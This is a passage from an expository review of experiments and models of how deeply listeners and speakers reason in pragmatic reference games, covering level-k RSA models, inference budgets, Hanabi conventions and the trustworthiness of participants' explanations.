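The estimates of choice sharpness support the same conclusion. When Franke and Degen fitted the averages assuming that every listener was at level 2, the best estimate was 1.6, implying rather indecisive choices. When they allowed for three levels, it rose to 5.9. At that value, a level-2 listener with no salience preference would choose the target on about 97% of complex trials. Much of the apparent indecision therefore came from averaging over people who were fairly consistent but at different levels. For speakers, most of whom share a level, the estimate rose only from 2.5 to 3.3.

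A theory of the average listener can fail to describe any actual listener. Franke and Degen illustrate this with attitudes to risk. If half the members of a group seek risk and the other half avoid it to the same degree, the group is risk-neutral on average. A theorist could then explain why it is rational to be risk-neutral, even though nobody in the group is.

### A larger replication

Mayn and Demberg repeated the listener experiment with a final sample of 254 people, five times as many as before, recruited from a deliberately wide range of educational backgrounds. They kept the 66 trials but replaced the monsters and robots with coloured shapes. On average, people picked the target on 72% of simple trials and 62% of complex ones. Simple trials were again reliably easier, and performance on complex trials was again above chance. Individuals varied even more than in the original study,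 with standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.21.

They then sorted people with latent profile analysis, a method that looks for groups with similar scores and is not told what a level-1 or level-2 listener should do. The solution with three groups came out roughly where the theory would put them:

- 86 people (34%) picked the target on at most 60% of simple trials, much like level 0.
- 67 people (26%) did better than that on simple trials but scored below about 70% on complex ones, much like level 1.
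- 101 people (40%) did well on both, much like level 2.

Level 1 had therefore gone from the largest group to the smallest, and level 2 from the smallest to the largest. Mayn and Demberg give chance as one possible reason, since Franke and Degen had only 51 listeners, and the pictures as another. *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) reports that some visual features of the original monsters and robots led people to the target without any pragmatic reasoning. This inflated scores on simple trials, so some people at level 0 may have been classified as level 1. In an earlier comparison by Mayn and Demberg, the original pictures produced a smaller level-0 group and a larger level-1 group than the shapes did.

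That helps explain why the level-1 group shrank, but not why level 2 grew from 14% to 40%. Chance probably doesn't explain that increase either, because the upper end of Franke and Degen's interval for level 2 was 24%.

The estimates probably differ partly because the two studies used different standards for level 2. If 14% of listeners always find the target on complex trials and the rest guess, the average is 57%, which is what Franke and Degen observed. If 40% always found it, the average would be 70%, but Mayn and Demberg observed 62%. If everyone else was guessing, Mayn and Demberg's level-2 group picked the target only about 80% of the time. Their analysis counted nine right out of twelve as doing well on complex trials. That would be a poor score for a level-2 listener as accurate as Franke and Degen estimated, and a guesser would be roughly nine times as likely to get it. The 40%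 therefore includes people who reason at level 2 on many trials but not nearly all of them, and some lucky guessers.

Individual scores did not fall into three neat clusters in any case. When Mayn and Demberg plotted each person's simple score against the complex one, the points shaded into one another across the whole range. About 30% of people did better on complex trials than on simple ones, which no level predicts. Lucky and unlucky guesses account for some of these cases, and some people may have misunderstood the instructions at first. (Mayn and Demberg had already removed those whose explanations at the end revealed a misunderstanding.)

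A standard test of whether data form clusters gave 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means random scatter and 1 means strong clustering. But with 12 trials of each kind, many people are bound to have identical scores, and the test treats identical scores as tight clusters. One common criterion for choosing the number of groups supported three and another supported four, and Mayn and Demberg chose three because the theory has three levels. The percentages are best read as a rough division of a continuous range.

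### Why single-trial and many-trial studies disagree

Sikos and colleagues concluded that listeners in these games rarely reason about an informative speaker, while both many-trial studies found a sizeable minority who do. The results are more similar than these conclusions suggest. The single-trial studies had no simple trials, because their games had a word for every feature, so their results should be compared with those from the complex trials in the many-trial studies, not with the 72% and 77% on simple trials. Listeners picked the target 57% and 62% of the time on the complex trials. In the single-trial experiments, the average over colour and shape words was between 48% and 55%.

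A minority of deep reasoners would also be hard to detect in a single-trial study. If Franke and Degen's 14% is right and everyone else guesses, 57% of single choices will go to the target. Sikos and colleagues had about 100 listeners for each type of word on these trials in their first and third experiments. With 100 people, 57% is well within the range that pure guessing would produce.

Some of the gap is probably real, though, because the presence of a minority of deep reasoners cannot explain why only 37% of listeners chose the target after a shape word in the bomb experiment. Differences in procedure may have contributed. People in the many-trial studies began with four practice trials as speakers, so they had already chosen messages, and the four possible messages stayed on the screen throughout. Frank and Goodman's listeners read one word and had to think of the alternatives on their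 own. In the first experiment by Sikos and colleagues, people spent an average of 16 seconds on their only choice. Sikos and colleagues suggest testing whether several trials, or switching between the two roles, would lead to more pragmatic reasoning. Learning from one trial to the next does not seem to be the main cause, since listeners in both many-trial studies improved very little, if at all, over the 66 trials.

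### Why speakers look more uniform than listeners

The two kinds of study agree much better about speakers. In the first experiment by Sikos and colleagues, 94% of speakers chose "mitt" over "blue" when the marked object was the blue mitt, and 90% chose "green" over "boot" when it was the green boot. Franke and Degen's estimate of sharpness implies that a level-1 speaker picks the more informative message about 91% of the time.

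Listeners inferred less from these speakers' words than the speakers' choices justified. When the marked object was the blue boot, 32% of speakers said "blue", against 6% when it was the blue mitt. A listener who knew these rates and found the objects equally salient would, on hearing "blue", put the probability that the speaker meant the boot at about 0.84. The same calculation for "boot" gives 0.87. The actual listeners in that experiment chose the target 49% of the time for "blue" and 46% for "boot".

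The contrast between the roles comes partly from how researchers define success. A speaker needs only level 1 reasoning to meet Grice's standard, but a listener needs level 2. In Franke and Degen's data, level 1 was the most common level in both roles, so the typical speaker met the standard and the typical listener did not.

The speaker's task is also easier to solve by looking at the screen. A speaker can find the more informative message by counting how many objects each message fits and picking the one that fits fewest. Franke and Degen describe most people in both roles as following a simple rule of this sort about how informative messages are. But a listener has to consider, for each object that fits the message she received, which other messages the speaker could have sent and, on complex trials, how well those would have worked.

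Speakers may be less uniform outside such games. Goodman and Frank point to a large body of evidence that speakers in general are egocentric and error-prone and have idiosyncratic preferences, and note that people who can choose their own words often say more than they need to. A participant who only picks one of two or four messages has little opportunity to show these tendencies. Franke and Degen recruited their speakers and listeners separately, so it is also unknown whether the same person reasons to the same depth in both roles.

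## Can a person's depth of reasoning be told apart from noise in their choices?

Franke and Degen found that listeners look indecisive in a model that puts them all at level 2, but far more consistent in one that lets their levels differ. Depth of reasoning and consistency of choice are competing explanations of the same data, so an estimate of one depends on what the researcher assumes about the other. Someone who reasons deeply but noisily can look like someone who reasons less deeply but chooses more consistently.

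### Two listeners who look the same

The two trials from earlier show how closely differences in depth of reasoning can resemble noise. On the complex trial, the screen shows a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the message is "red". With $\alpha = 1$, a level-2 listener gives the red circle a probability of 3/5. A level-4 listener reasons two steps further, assuming a level-3 speaker who assumes a level-2 listener.

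If the level-3 speaker means the red circle, "red" would lead her listener to it with probability 3/5 and "circle" with probability 1/3, so she says "red" 9/14 of the time. If she means the triangle, "red" would work with probability 2/5 and "triangle" would always work, so she says "red" 2/7 of the time. The level-4 listener compares these rates and gives the red circle a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69. On the simple trial, the same steps give the red square a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83.

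A level-2 listener can get almost exactly the same results with a higher $\alpha$:

| Listener | α | Complex trial | Simple trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Level 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Level 2 | about 1.8 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Complex trials cannot separate the level-2 listener from the level-4 listener, and simple trials barely can. In 12 simple trials, the level-4 listener would find the target 10 times on average and the level-2 listener 9.8 times. Even a perfect score is only about 1.25 times as probable for the level-4 listener as for the level-2 listener. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need nearly 4,000 simple trials from the same person.

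More depth doesn't always help, either. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a listener who keeps adding levels never gets beyond 0.75 on the simple trial and about 0.60 on the complex one, the same values the level-2 listener reaches with $\alpha = 1$. In *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) analysed what happens when the reasoning continues indefinitely. They found that further levels bring the speaker and listener towards the most effective use of the available messages only when $\alpha$ is at least 1.

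Scontras and colleagues note that modellers have encountered this trade-off in real data and could not determine both numbers. Knowing $\alpha$ from another source would help, but Scontras and colleagues see no good way to set it in advance. An experimenter could tell participants that the speaker is careful or careless, but this may lead them to draw unintended inferences.

For a listener, $\alpha$ describes the speaker she imagines, but it shows up as noise in her own choices because RSA listeners choose in proportion to their beliefs. At $\alpha = 0$, the imagined speaker picks true messages at random, and the level-2 listener becomes the same as the level-1 listener. So if $\alpha$ can vary from person to person, there is no sharp boundary between these two levels.

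### Depth as a budget

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) proposed a way to estimate depth directly. The method comes from AI research, where a system that assists people may need to infer what they want from imperfect behaviour. The usual approach, the Boltzmann model (another name for the soft-max rule), treats all errors as noise around the right answer.

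Jacob and colleagues object that a Boltzmann model ignores how hard the right answer is to find. They describe someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and heads for the orange star when the route is easy to work out. When finding the route takes more searching, the same person settles for the blue star, even though the orange one is no farther away. A limit on how far ahead the person searches explains the switch, but a Boltzmann model can't, because the value of each option hasn't changed.

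Their latent inference budget model therefore gives each person, or each group of people, a probability distribution over the number of reasoning steps. "Latent" means that nobody observes the number and the researcher has to infer it from behaviour. For a speaker in a reference game, the chance of sending a message is an average over the possible budgets:

$$P(m \mid o) = \sum_b p(b)\,S_b(m \mid o)$$

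Here $p(b)$ is the probability that the speaker uses budget $b$, and $S_b(m \mid o)$ is how often a speaker with that budget would send message $m$ for object $o$. A budget of 0 is a literal speaker and a budget of 1 is the level-1 speaker. A budget of 2 is the level-3 speaker, because each extra unit adds both a listener and a speaker. Fitting the model means finding the budget probabilities and other parameters that make the observed messages most probable. This model lets a person's depth of reasoning vary from trial to trial, whereas Franke and Degen's mixture model assigned each person one level for the whole experiment.

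Trying every possible budget could take a lot of computing. The method avoids this when the reasoning is an anytime algorithm, a procedure that can stop after any step with a usable answer and that builds each step on the one before. RSA qualifies because each speaker or listener follows from the previous one by a single equation, so computing the deepest speaker also produces all the shallower ones.

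To check the method, Jacob and colleagues simulated five maze-walkers who looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The model recovered these depths almost perfectly, and it predicted 44% of the walkers' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. But the walkers searched in exactly the way the model assumes. Jacob and colleagues ran no equivalent test with simulated speakers of known depth, so the maze result is only weak evidence that the method can recover depth from language.

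### Budgets in a colour game

The language data came from an existing collection of 948 games with 46,994 rounds. In each round, a speaker and a listener saw the same three colour patches. The speaker knew which was the target and described it in her own words, and the listener clicked on a patch. Free wording makes this much closer to conversation than a choice among four pictures, but it also makes the RSA speaker's choices impossible to calculate exactly, because she would have to compare every possible description. So Jacob and colleagues trained one neural network to act as the literal listener and another to generate plausible descriptions, and compared only a sample of those.

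They estimated budgets for groups of people rather than for individuals. In one analysis they divided the rounds into easy, medium and hard by how similar the colours looked, and the model assigned non-literal speakers only to the hard rounds. In another they sorted the pairs of players into six groups by success rate. The model treated the least successful pairs as entirely literal and the more successful ones as a mixture of literal and pragmatic speakers.

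These patterns are plausible, but the model that produced them predicted behaviour hardly any better than its rivals. The first column of figures in the table gives the percentage of rounds in which each model picked the speaker's target patch from the speaker's description. The second gives the percentage in which it picked the patch the listener clicked.

| Model | Speaker's target | Listener's click |
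|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | 83.3 | 80.4 |
| One fixed round of reasoning | 83.0 | 81.8 |
| Sharpness varies with success | 83.9 | 82.3 |
| Budget varies with success | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| Sharpness varies with difficulty | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Budget varies with difficulty | 82.7 | 82.1 |

The test set held a tenth of the data, roughly 4,700 rounds, so each figure is uncertain by about a percentage point either way. The budget model was ahead of the sharpness (Boltzmann) model by 0.1 and 0.8 points with grouping by success, and behind by 0.8 and 0.6 with grouping by difficulty. Jacob and colleagues prefer the budgets because they vary more meaningfully with difficulty and success than the sharpness estimates do. That is a reason to find the budgets useful, but not evidence that speakers differed in depth rather than sharpness.

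The comparison could not have settled that question anyway, because Jacob and colleagues never fitted budget and sharpness together. The budget model has no sharpness parameter, so its speakers always choose as if $\alpha$ were 1, and the sharpness model fixes the depth at one round. Any real difference in sharpness between the groups could therefore only appear in the budget model as a difference in budgets.

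The groups raise two further problems. First, on an easy round with three very different colours, "blue" is a good description whether or not the speaker has thought about the listener. The literal and pragmatic speakers say much the same thing, so an estimated budget of 0 may only mean that pragmatic reasoning would have barely changed the description. Second, a pair's success depends on how well the speaker described the colours, which the model also used to estimate the budget. A speaker who had a richer colour vocabulary or took more care might get a higher estimated budget for that reason.

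The same method gave more convincing results for chess, where the budget is the number of positions a player explores. Estimated budgets rose with the players' ratings and with the time allowed per game. The time limit restricts how much players can think and is set independently of their moves, whereas the colour game had no comparable limit.

Besides limited reasoning steps and noisy choices, imperfect memory could also explain a person's errors. *More Than Irrational* (2025) lists inference budgets as one explanation of irrational behaviour but develops another, in which people act sensibly on beliefs that imperfect memory has distorted. In a reference game, a listener who forgets which messages were available could make much the same mistakes as one who stopped reasoning early.

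### When people exceed every modelled level

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), a large study of the card game Hanabi, faced a different obstacle. It compared human players with AI agents of increasing reasoning depth. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see their partner's cards but not their own. They work together to play cards of each colour in ascending order. A player can give a limited number of hints about which of the partner's cards are a certain colour or number, and the team loses a life when someone plays a wrong card.

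A hint often conveys more than it literally says. If someone tells her partner that a card is red, the partner may take this to mean "play it now". To measure this extra meaning, Fukushima and Puphal calculated how likely each played card was to fail given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They subtracted the actual failure rate and called the difference the convention gap. If the literal information implies that 40% of plays should fail and only 20% do, the gap is 20 percentage points.

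The agents had five levels, which are rounds of training and do not correspond to the levels of speakers and listeners in a reference game. The first-level agent learned to interpret its partner's past actions only by their literal content, and each later agent learned to interpret them as if an agent one level below had taken them. The gap rose from 1.6 points for the first level to 21.7 for the fifth. Human players had a gap of 26.2 points in 425 games logged on a public website.

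Before fitting their model, Fukushima and Puphal registered a plan to estimate how deeply people reason by describing the human results as a mixture of the five levels. A single number, allowed to go up to 8, set how much weight the deeper levels got. In all 2,000 resamplings of the data, the best estimate of that number was at the edge of the allowed range. They had decided in advance to report no depth if this happened.

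The researchers sorted plays into 20 informative categories, using such things as the last hint and what the player already knew about the card. In 16 of them, the human gap was larger than the gap for any of the five levels, so no weighted average of the levels could match it. Adding a constant bonus of about 14 points for those 16 categories raised the share of the variation that the model explained from 10% to 58%, but the depth estimate still ran to the edge of its range in nearly every resampling.

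Most of these players had probably learned the extra meaning beforehand rather than worked it out during the game. The website's community publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to newcomers. In one of them, the "finesse", a player hints at one card to get her partner to play another, which the partner finds by its position in the hand. After a colour hint about another card, people sometimes immediately played a card about which they had received no hint. Based on literal information alone, 70% of these plays should have failed, but only 6% did. The agents hardly ever made such plays. Even players with only one recorded game together had a gap of 22 points, which suggests that they knew the system before they played together.

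A player who has memorised a rule like this can act as though she had reasoned through many layers without reasoning about her partner at all. Fukushima and Puphal make the same point about their measure, which captures how far play departs from the literal prediction, not how the player chose. They also fitted the four categories where people stayed within the agents' range and got a depth of 4.3. They had not registered this analysis in advance, and they draw no conclusion from it. In three of those categories, agents from level 2 upwards behaved almost alike, so the fit could hardly distinguish which of these agents people resemble.

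### Trials on which the levels disagree

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, state the condition a better design must meet. A game can reveal depth of reasoning up to level K only if players at each level from 0 to K choose a different action. The paper tests AI language models, but the condition applies to any kind of player.

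A game can easily fail to distinguish between depths of reasoning. Suppose two people each claim part of a pile of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-0 player claims some bundle, and a level-1 player claims everything else. A level-2 player expects the level-1 claim, so she claims what is left, which is the original bundle. Her choice is the same as that of someone who hasn't thought about the other player at all. To avoid this, Zhang and Sarkar designed a game in which players pick numbers up to 20. Levels 0 to 9 each have a different answer, choosing 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13 respectively, and the sequence repeats from level 10.

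In a reference game with two plausible objects, a listener who always takes the best option can only pick one object, pick the other, or toss a coin, so one type of trial separates very few levels. Combining simple and complex trials therefore helps. Suppose a listener finds the target on 95% of simple trials and half of complex ones. Level 1 fits her choices well. A level-2 listener with a high enough $\alpha$ to score 95% on simple trials would score about 90% on complex ones, so no value of $\alpha$ lets level 2 reproduce her pattern. Franke and Degen argue more generally that no single type in their model can imitate all the others just by being more or less noisy.

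The argument works best for people with clear-cut scores. Someone who gets 8 of 12 simple trials and 6 of 12 complex ones right could be a level-1 listener who chooses in proportion to her beliefs, or a level-2 listener who imagines a careless speaker. Franke and Degen assumed the same sharpness for all listeners, which helps to decide such cases, but they call this a simplifying assumption.

Telling level 2 from level 4 is harder, but it would help to change the message in the complex trial from "red" to "circle". A level-2 listener then gives the blue circle a probability of 2/3 for any $\alpha$, because her imagined speaker finds "red" and "circle" equally good for the red circle and picks between them at random. A level-4 listener expects the speaker to prefer "red" for the red circle, so she gives the blue circle a probability of 0.74 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.98 when $\alpha = 4$. Franke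 and Degen left this combination out of their fillers because it requires an inference of its own. But a level-2 listener who always picks the likelier object would still choose the blue circle every time, so it would be safer to have people bet on the objects, as Frank and Goodman did.

Trials on which two levels prefer opposite objects would be better still, because neither guessing nor extra consistency can turn one preference into the other. In *Teasing apart models of pragmatics using optimal reference game design*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2022) developed a computer search for such trials. It checked all valid arrangements of four words and four objects for ones where two models ranked the objects differently for values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 3.

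In one of the arrangements it found, the speaker says "ball" and two bags contain a ball. The first bag also holds an apple, which no other bag has. The second also holds two other things, each of which appears in one other bag. A level-1 listener favours the first bag, because a speaker naming an item at random would say "ball" half the time for that bag and a third of the time for the second. A level-2 listener with $\alpha$ above 1 favours the second, because a speaker who meant the first could have said "apple".

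Of 119 listeners who each made one choice, 71% picked the first bag and 23% the second. This looks like level 1 reasoning, but Zhou and colleagues, who were comparing models rather than depths, found another explanation. In a variant of RSA, the speaker also tends to use words that she uses often in general, which makes "ball" a more natural description of the first bag. This variant was compatible with people's choices after either one or two rounds of mutual reasoning, each over a wide range of $\alpha$. The trial ruled out standard RSA, at least at the depths they tested, but accepting the variant would still not tell a researcher how many steps people had taken.

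## Does choosing the right object show that a listener reasoned about the speaker?

All of these methods infer people's reasoning from their choices, but Mayn and Demberg also asked people directly. In each of the four experiments of *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* (2023), about 60 people played 66 trials of Franke and Degen's listener game. They then saw one simple and one complex trial again, chose an object and typed a reason for the choice. Two annotators, one of whom did not know the purpose of the study, sorted the reasons into categories.

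An explanation counted as correct reasoning if it referred to what the speaker could have sent instead, as in "if they had meant the triangle, they would have sent 'triangle'". Some people said they had guessed, and the rest gave other reasons.

### Which way the hat was facing

The first experiment used Franke and Degen's original pictures. In one simple trial, the message was a red hat, and both a robot and a green monster wore one. The speaker had no message for "robot", so the robot was the target. On simple trials, 27.5% of the explanations for correct choices mentioned neither guessing nor what the speaker could have sent.

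Most of these people had picked the creature that looked most like the message. The robot's hat faced the same way as the one in the message, and the monster's faced the other way. Messages that showed a creature had a similar clue, because the creature was bareheaded. The target wore a scarf, so its head was bare too, while the competitor wore a hat.

Most of the people who gave such reasons found the target on nearly every simple trial, so their scores looked like those of people who had reasoned about the speaker. Their choices were also about as stable. Across the four experiments, 33 of the 38 people who relied on resemblance in the simple trial chose the target both times they saw it, as did 78 of the 88 who reasoned correctly.

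In the second experiment, Mayn and Demberg kept the pictures but changed which messages were missing. The speaker could now send "robot" and "scarf" but not "purple monster" or "blue hat". This should not affect a listener at any level of reasoning, because every trial keeps the same logical structure, but it had a large effect on real listeners. The odds of choosing the target over the competitor were nearly nine times as high on simple trials as on complex ones in the first experiment, but only about 1.6 times as high in the second, where the difference could have been chance. The robot is the only creature that isn't a monster, and the scarf is the only accessory that isn't a hat, so the features without a message in the original game were also the ones that stood out. This helped people find the target. After the messages changed, relying on what stood out often led them away from it.

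The third experiment went back to the original game but gave the speaker all six messages. Reasoning can't solve the simple trials in this version, because a speaker who meant the robot could have sent "robot". People still favoured the old target, with odds about three times as high as on complex trials. Among those who mentioned neither guessing nor the speaker's alternatives, 89% chose it. This is the strongest evidence of the four that the pictures inflated scores, because the odds don't depend on how people explained their choices.

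The last experiment replaced the creatures with coloured shapes. Only one person now mentioned resemblance, having matched an outline of a circle to a blue circle because blue was "nearest to clear". The odds of a correct choice were still about 3.5 times as high on simple trials as on complex ones, so the difference does not come only from the pictures.

Franke and Degen's averages are therefore fairly reliable, but the levels they assigned to individuals are less so. Mayn and Demberg sorted people once by their scores and once by their explanations, then compared the two groupings using two measures of agreement that run from 0 to 1. Both measures were 0.13 for the monsters and robots, compared with 0.56 and 0.51 for the shapes.

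### What people said they were doing

Mayn and Demberg used the shapes again in their larger study, *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026), and collected explanations from 292 listeners. On the simple trial, 51% described reasoning about what the speaker could have sent instead, and 25% said they had guessed. On the complex trial, 34% described such reasoning and 44% said they had guessed. Some guessers broke the tie by, for example, taking the first object on the screen, or picking a circle because the last answer had been a triangle. A few people chose a colour because they liked it or found it brighter.

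People who described correct reasoning on the simple trial had found the target on 90% of simple trials during the game, while those who described it on the complex trial had found the target on only 75% of complex trials. If reasoning always leads to the target and people guess whenever they don't reason, the first group reasoned on about four in five simple trials and the second on only about half of the complex ones.

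Incomplete reasoning could also produce a score of 75%. Suppose the objects are a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the message is "red". A listener who considers only the triangle may think that the speaker would have sent "triangle" for it. She would then choose the red circle, which is the target, and give a reason that sounds correct. But a listener who considers only the red circle could equally think that the speaker would have sent "circle" for it, unless she notices that "circle" also fits the blue one. About as many people should therefore have chosen the triangle and given the same kind of reason. Hardly anyone seems to have done so, because at most two people's explanations of the complex trial fell into the category that would include such an answer.

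Two other groups had low scores for reasons that had little to do with depth of reasoning. The 23 people in the first group misread the rules. They knew that the speaker had no message for "square" or "blue", and concluded that the speaker couldn't mean a square or anything blue. When the message "red" fitted a square and a triangle, they ruled out the square, which was the target. Ruling out objects that the speaker can't have meant is sensible, but because they had misread the rules, they found the target on only 23% of simple trials.

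The 15 people in the second group took "red" to mean "the one that is not red". If two objects are red and one is blue, this reading picks out only the blue one. They chose the target on 15% of simple trials and 36% of complex ones. They can't have read every message this way, since they got at least 80% of the unambiguous trials right. They may have preferred whichever reading left only one candidate.

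Pairs of people can communicate successfully with a flexible code like this. Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016), in *Instantaneous Conventions*, gave people a cooperative task in which they could exchange only minimal signals. The players changed their conventions to suit the situation, and successfully used the same signal to mean opposite things on different trials. A listener who takes "red" to mean "not red" may therefore be thinking quite hard about what the speaker is trying to do, but a scoring system based on the three levels counts her choice as an error. Duff and colleagues later told listeners after each trial whether they had found the intended object, partly to discourage this interpretation of "red", and the interpretation almost disappeared.

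### Comparing explanations with scores

Mayn and Demberg excluded both groups, then sorted the remaining 254 listeners into three classes by score. The table compares those classes with what the listeners said about the two trials.

| Class by score | Guessed on both | Reasoned on simple only | Reasoned on both | Reasoned on complex only | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (86 people) | **45** | 3 | 2 | 5 | 31 |
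| Level 1 (67 people) | 13 | **21** | 14 | 0 | 19 |
| Level 2 (101 people) | 2 | 17 | **70** | 2 | 10 |

The figures in bold count the people whose explanations matched their class. Leaving out the last column, 45 of 55 people matched at level 0, 21 of 48 at level 1, and 70 of 89 at level 2. The level 2 figure becomes 70 of 91 if we include the two people who reasoned only on the complex trial, as the count for level 0 does. The match at level 0 is less impressive than it looks, because more than a third of that class gave answers the annotators could not use, such as "Because it felt right".

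Scores identified level 1 least reliably, partly because people could score well by guessing. Sixty people said they had guessed on both trials. Someone who guesses on twelve simple trials has about a 19% chance of getting eight or more right, which was roughly enough to leave the level-0 class. Luck alone should therefore have moved about 12 of the 60 out of that class, and 15 actually left it.

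Luck can't account for most of the 17 people in the level-2 class who said they had guessed on the complex trial, though Mayn and Demberg also suggest it as an explanation for them. Altogether, 41 people reported reasoning on the simple trial and guessing on the complex one. Reaching the level-2 class took about nine correct complex trials out of twelve, and a guesser has a 7% chance of that, so we would expect about three of the 41 to get there by luck, not 17. Many of the 17 probably had a method that worked but either didn't use it on the repeated trial or couldn't put it into words.

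Another 14 people scored at level 1 but explained both trials correctly. They may have worked out the complex trials late in the game. Duff and colleagues compared these data with a simulation and found that scores on complex trials rose during the game while scores on simple trials did not, which would fit this explanation. But the questions may also have helped, because everyone explained the simple trial first. A person who had just written "they would have sent 'triangle'" could easily try the same idea on the complex trial.

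### Does anyone reason like the level-1 listener?

The explanations raise a more basic problem for level 1. The level-1 formula assumes a literal speaker and uses only the number of messages that apply to each object, but none of the people whose explanations fitted level 1 described anything like this. They said the speaker would have sent "triangle" for the red triangle, which assumes a speaker who is trying to be understood.

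In *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages* (2025), Mayn, Duff and colleagues tested whether people can reason as the formula describes. They replaced the human speaker with a computer program called "basic message picker" and told participants that it picked at random from the messages that were true of its object. Participants first practised choosing messages as the program would, with feedback. Then they received its messages and divided 100 points among the three objects according to how likely each was to be the program's object.

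On a simple trial, a literal listener gives the target 50 of the 100 points, and a level-1 listener gives it 66 or 67. Someone who treats the program as a careful speaker should give it close to 100. In the standard RSA model, any listener above level 0 gives the target at least two thirds of the points. This minimum holds even in the model that Mayn and colleagues built for listeners who doubt the speaker's ability, when the listener is certain that the speaker is literal.

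Of the 79 people in the analysis, only one averaged close to two thirds in the first half of the experiment. Most averaged close to 50. A few gave the target more because, despite the instructions, they expected the program to behave sensibly.

People might have overlooked that the objects had different numbers of messages. To check this, the researchers trained 38 participants between the two halves. For each object, these participants had to tick every message the program could have sent, and they could not continue until they had it right. In the second half they did the same without feedback, and about 95% of their answers were correct. Even so, only three of the 38 averaged close to two thirds, compared with two of the 41 who had no training. The other 35 trained participants could list the possible messages accurately but did not use them to work out which object was more likely.

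A rating of 50 can have other causes. Some people may have tried the calculation and got it wrong, as people often do with probabilities. They may also have put in less effort for a program than they would for a person. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that the instructions did not say how the program's object was selected on each trial. If the triangle came up twice as often as the square because it had twice as many messages, the two differences would cancel out and 50 would be the right answer. The researchers doubt that many people assumed this, but suggest telling participants in future that all the objects are equally likely.

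The experiment also had no group with a human speaker, so the contrast with ordinary reference games relies on other studies. Still, the level-1 formula probably doesn't describe what people do in those games. Hardly anyone followed it in this experiment, where the speaker matched its assumptions exactly, and people who solve simple trials with a supposedly human speaker describe their reasoning differently.

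A listener who considers the speaker's intentions may still solve the simple trials but not the complex ones. Mayn and Demberg point out that a listener can solve a simple trial by comparing the two objects that fit the message and ignoring the distractor. On a complex trial the distractor matters, because "circle" is an ambiguous message for the red circle only because it also fits the blue one. A listener who looks only at the two red objects will find that each has another message, and will have to guess. She could believe that the speaker is trying to be clear and still get the same scores as someone who assumes a literal speaker.

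Duff and colleagues represent level 1 in their simulation with a rule that uses no probabilities. Their simulated listener looks for an object that fits the message and no other available message. Only the red square qualifies on the simple trial, but neither red object does on the complex trial, so the listener has to try another method or guess. The rule separates simple from complex trials in the same way as the formula, and it is much easier to follow.

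We don't know which of these procedures, if either, people use. But both suggest that "level 1" is best treated as a description of the trials a person can solve, not as evidence that she thinks the speaker chooses messages at random. It may not even be evidence that she uses fewer steps of reasoning about the speaker than a level-2 listener does, since the two could differ instead in how many objects they consider.

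### How far to trust the explanations

People gave their reasons only after the game, and may have thought of them only when asked. The repeated trials in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task* give a rough idea of how often this happened. Everyone who explained the simple trial correctly chose the target the second time, but only 89% had chosen it the first time. For the complex trial, the first-time figure was 85%. If people who reason always choose the target and people who guess choose it half the time, about 23% of those who explained the simple trial correctly had guessed the first time. For the complex trial, the estimate is about 31%. Some of the people counted as guessing may have worked out the answer later in the game, and others may have reasoned the first time but clicked on the wrong object.

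People can also be influenced by something they never mention. Mayn and Demberg give the example of a well-known reasoning puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as that a D on one face always goes with a 3 on the reverse. People tend to choose the cards that the rule names, but never give this as their reason. Something similar may have happened in the first experiment, which used monsters and robots. People who said they had guessed on the simple trial still averaged 66% on simple trials, while guessers in the 2026 study, who saw shapes, were close to 50%. The pictures may have influenced some guessers in the first experiment without their noticing, but there were too few of them to be sure.

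Research on other kinds of decision gives some reason to trust people's reports of how they chose, but also reason for caution. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine respects, and then asked how they had decided. Between 35% and 47% of people correctly described every part of the decision method that best fitted their choices, compared with about 17% expected by chance. They also did better than observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy, so they weren't just inferring their method from what they had chosen. But more than half got some part of it wrong, even though the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which listeners in the reference game were not told to do.

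People's reports of their own decisions may be least accurate when the decision was close. In *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021), a brain–computer interface estimated from brain activity which of two objects participants had decided to attend to. Participants saw feedback, which was false on a quarter of the trials, before reporting which object they had chosen. When the internal evidence for their decision was weak, they made up answers with high confidence. If the same is true of reference games, we should be most careful with listeners' explanations of complex trials, where they may have only a slight preference for one object.

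The explanations are still useful, though some deserve more trust than others. Someone who says she picked the robot because of its hat has little reason to make that up, and a researcher can check by changing the pictures, as Mayn and Demberg did. Explanations also reveal misread rules and unexpected codes that researchers would otherwise mistake for shallow reasoning. A correct explanation shows that the person can produce the argument when asked, but not that she used it throughout the game. For that, we also need her scores from a game in which the pictures don't give the answer away.

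## What does a further level of reasoning gain, and what does it cost?

A level-2 listener has to consider more objects and messages than a level-1 listener. Duff and colleagues wrote each strategy for their simulated listeners as a series of yes-or-no checks of whether a message fits an object, so the difference can be counted in checks.

### Counting the checks

On the complex trial, the screen shows a red circle, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the message is "red". The speaker could also have sent "green", "circle" or "triangle".

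The literal listener checks "red" against the three objects, finds that it fits two of them, and guesses. That takes three checks.

The level-1 listener starts with the same three checks. For each red object, she then checks whether any of the other three messages also fits, which brings the total to at most nine checks. Each of the two red objects does fit another message, so she still has to guess.

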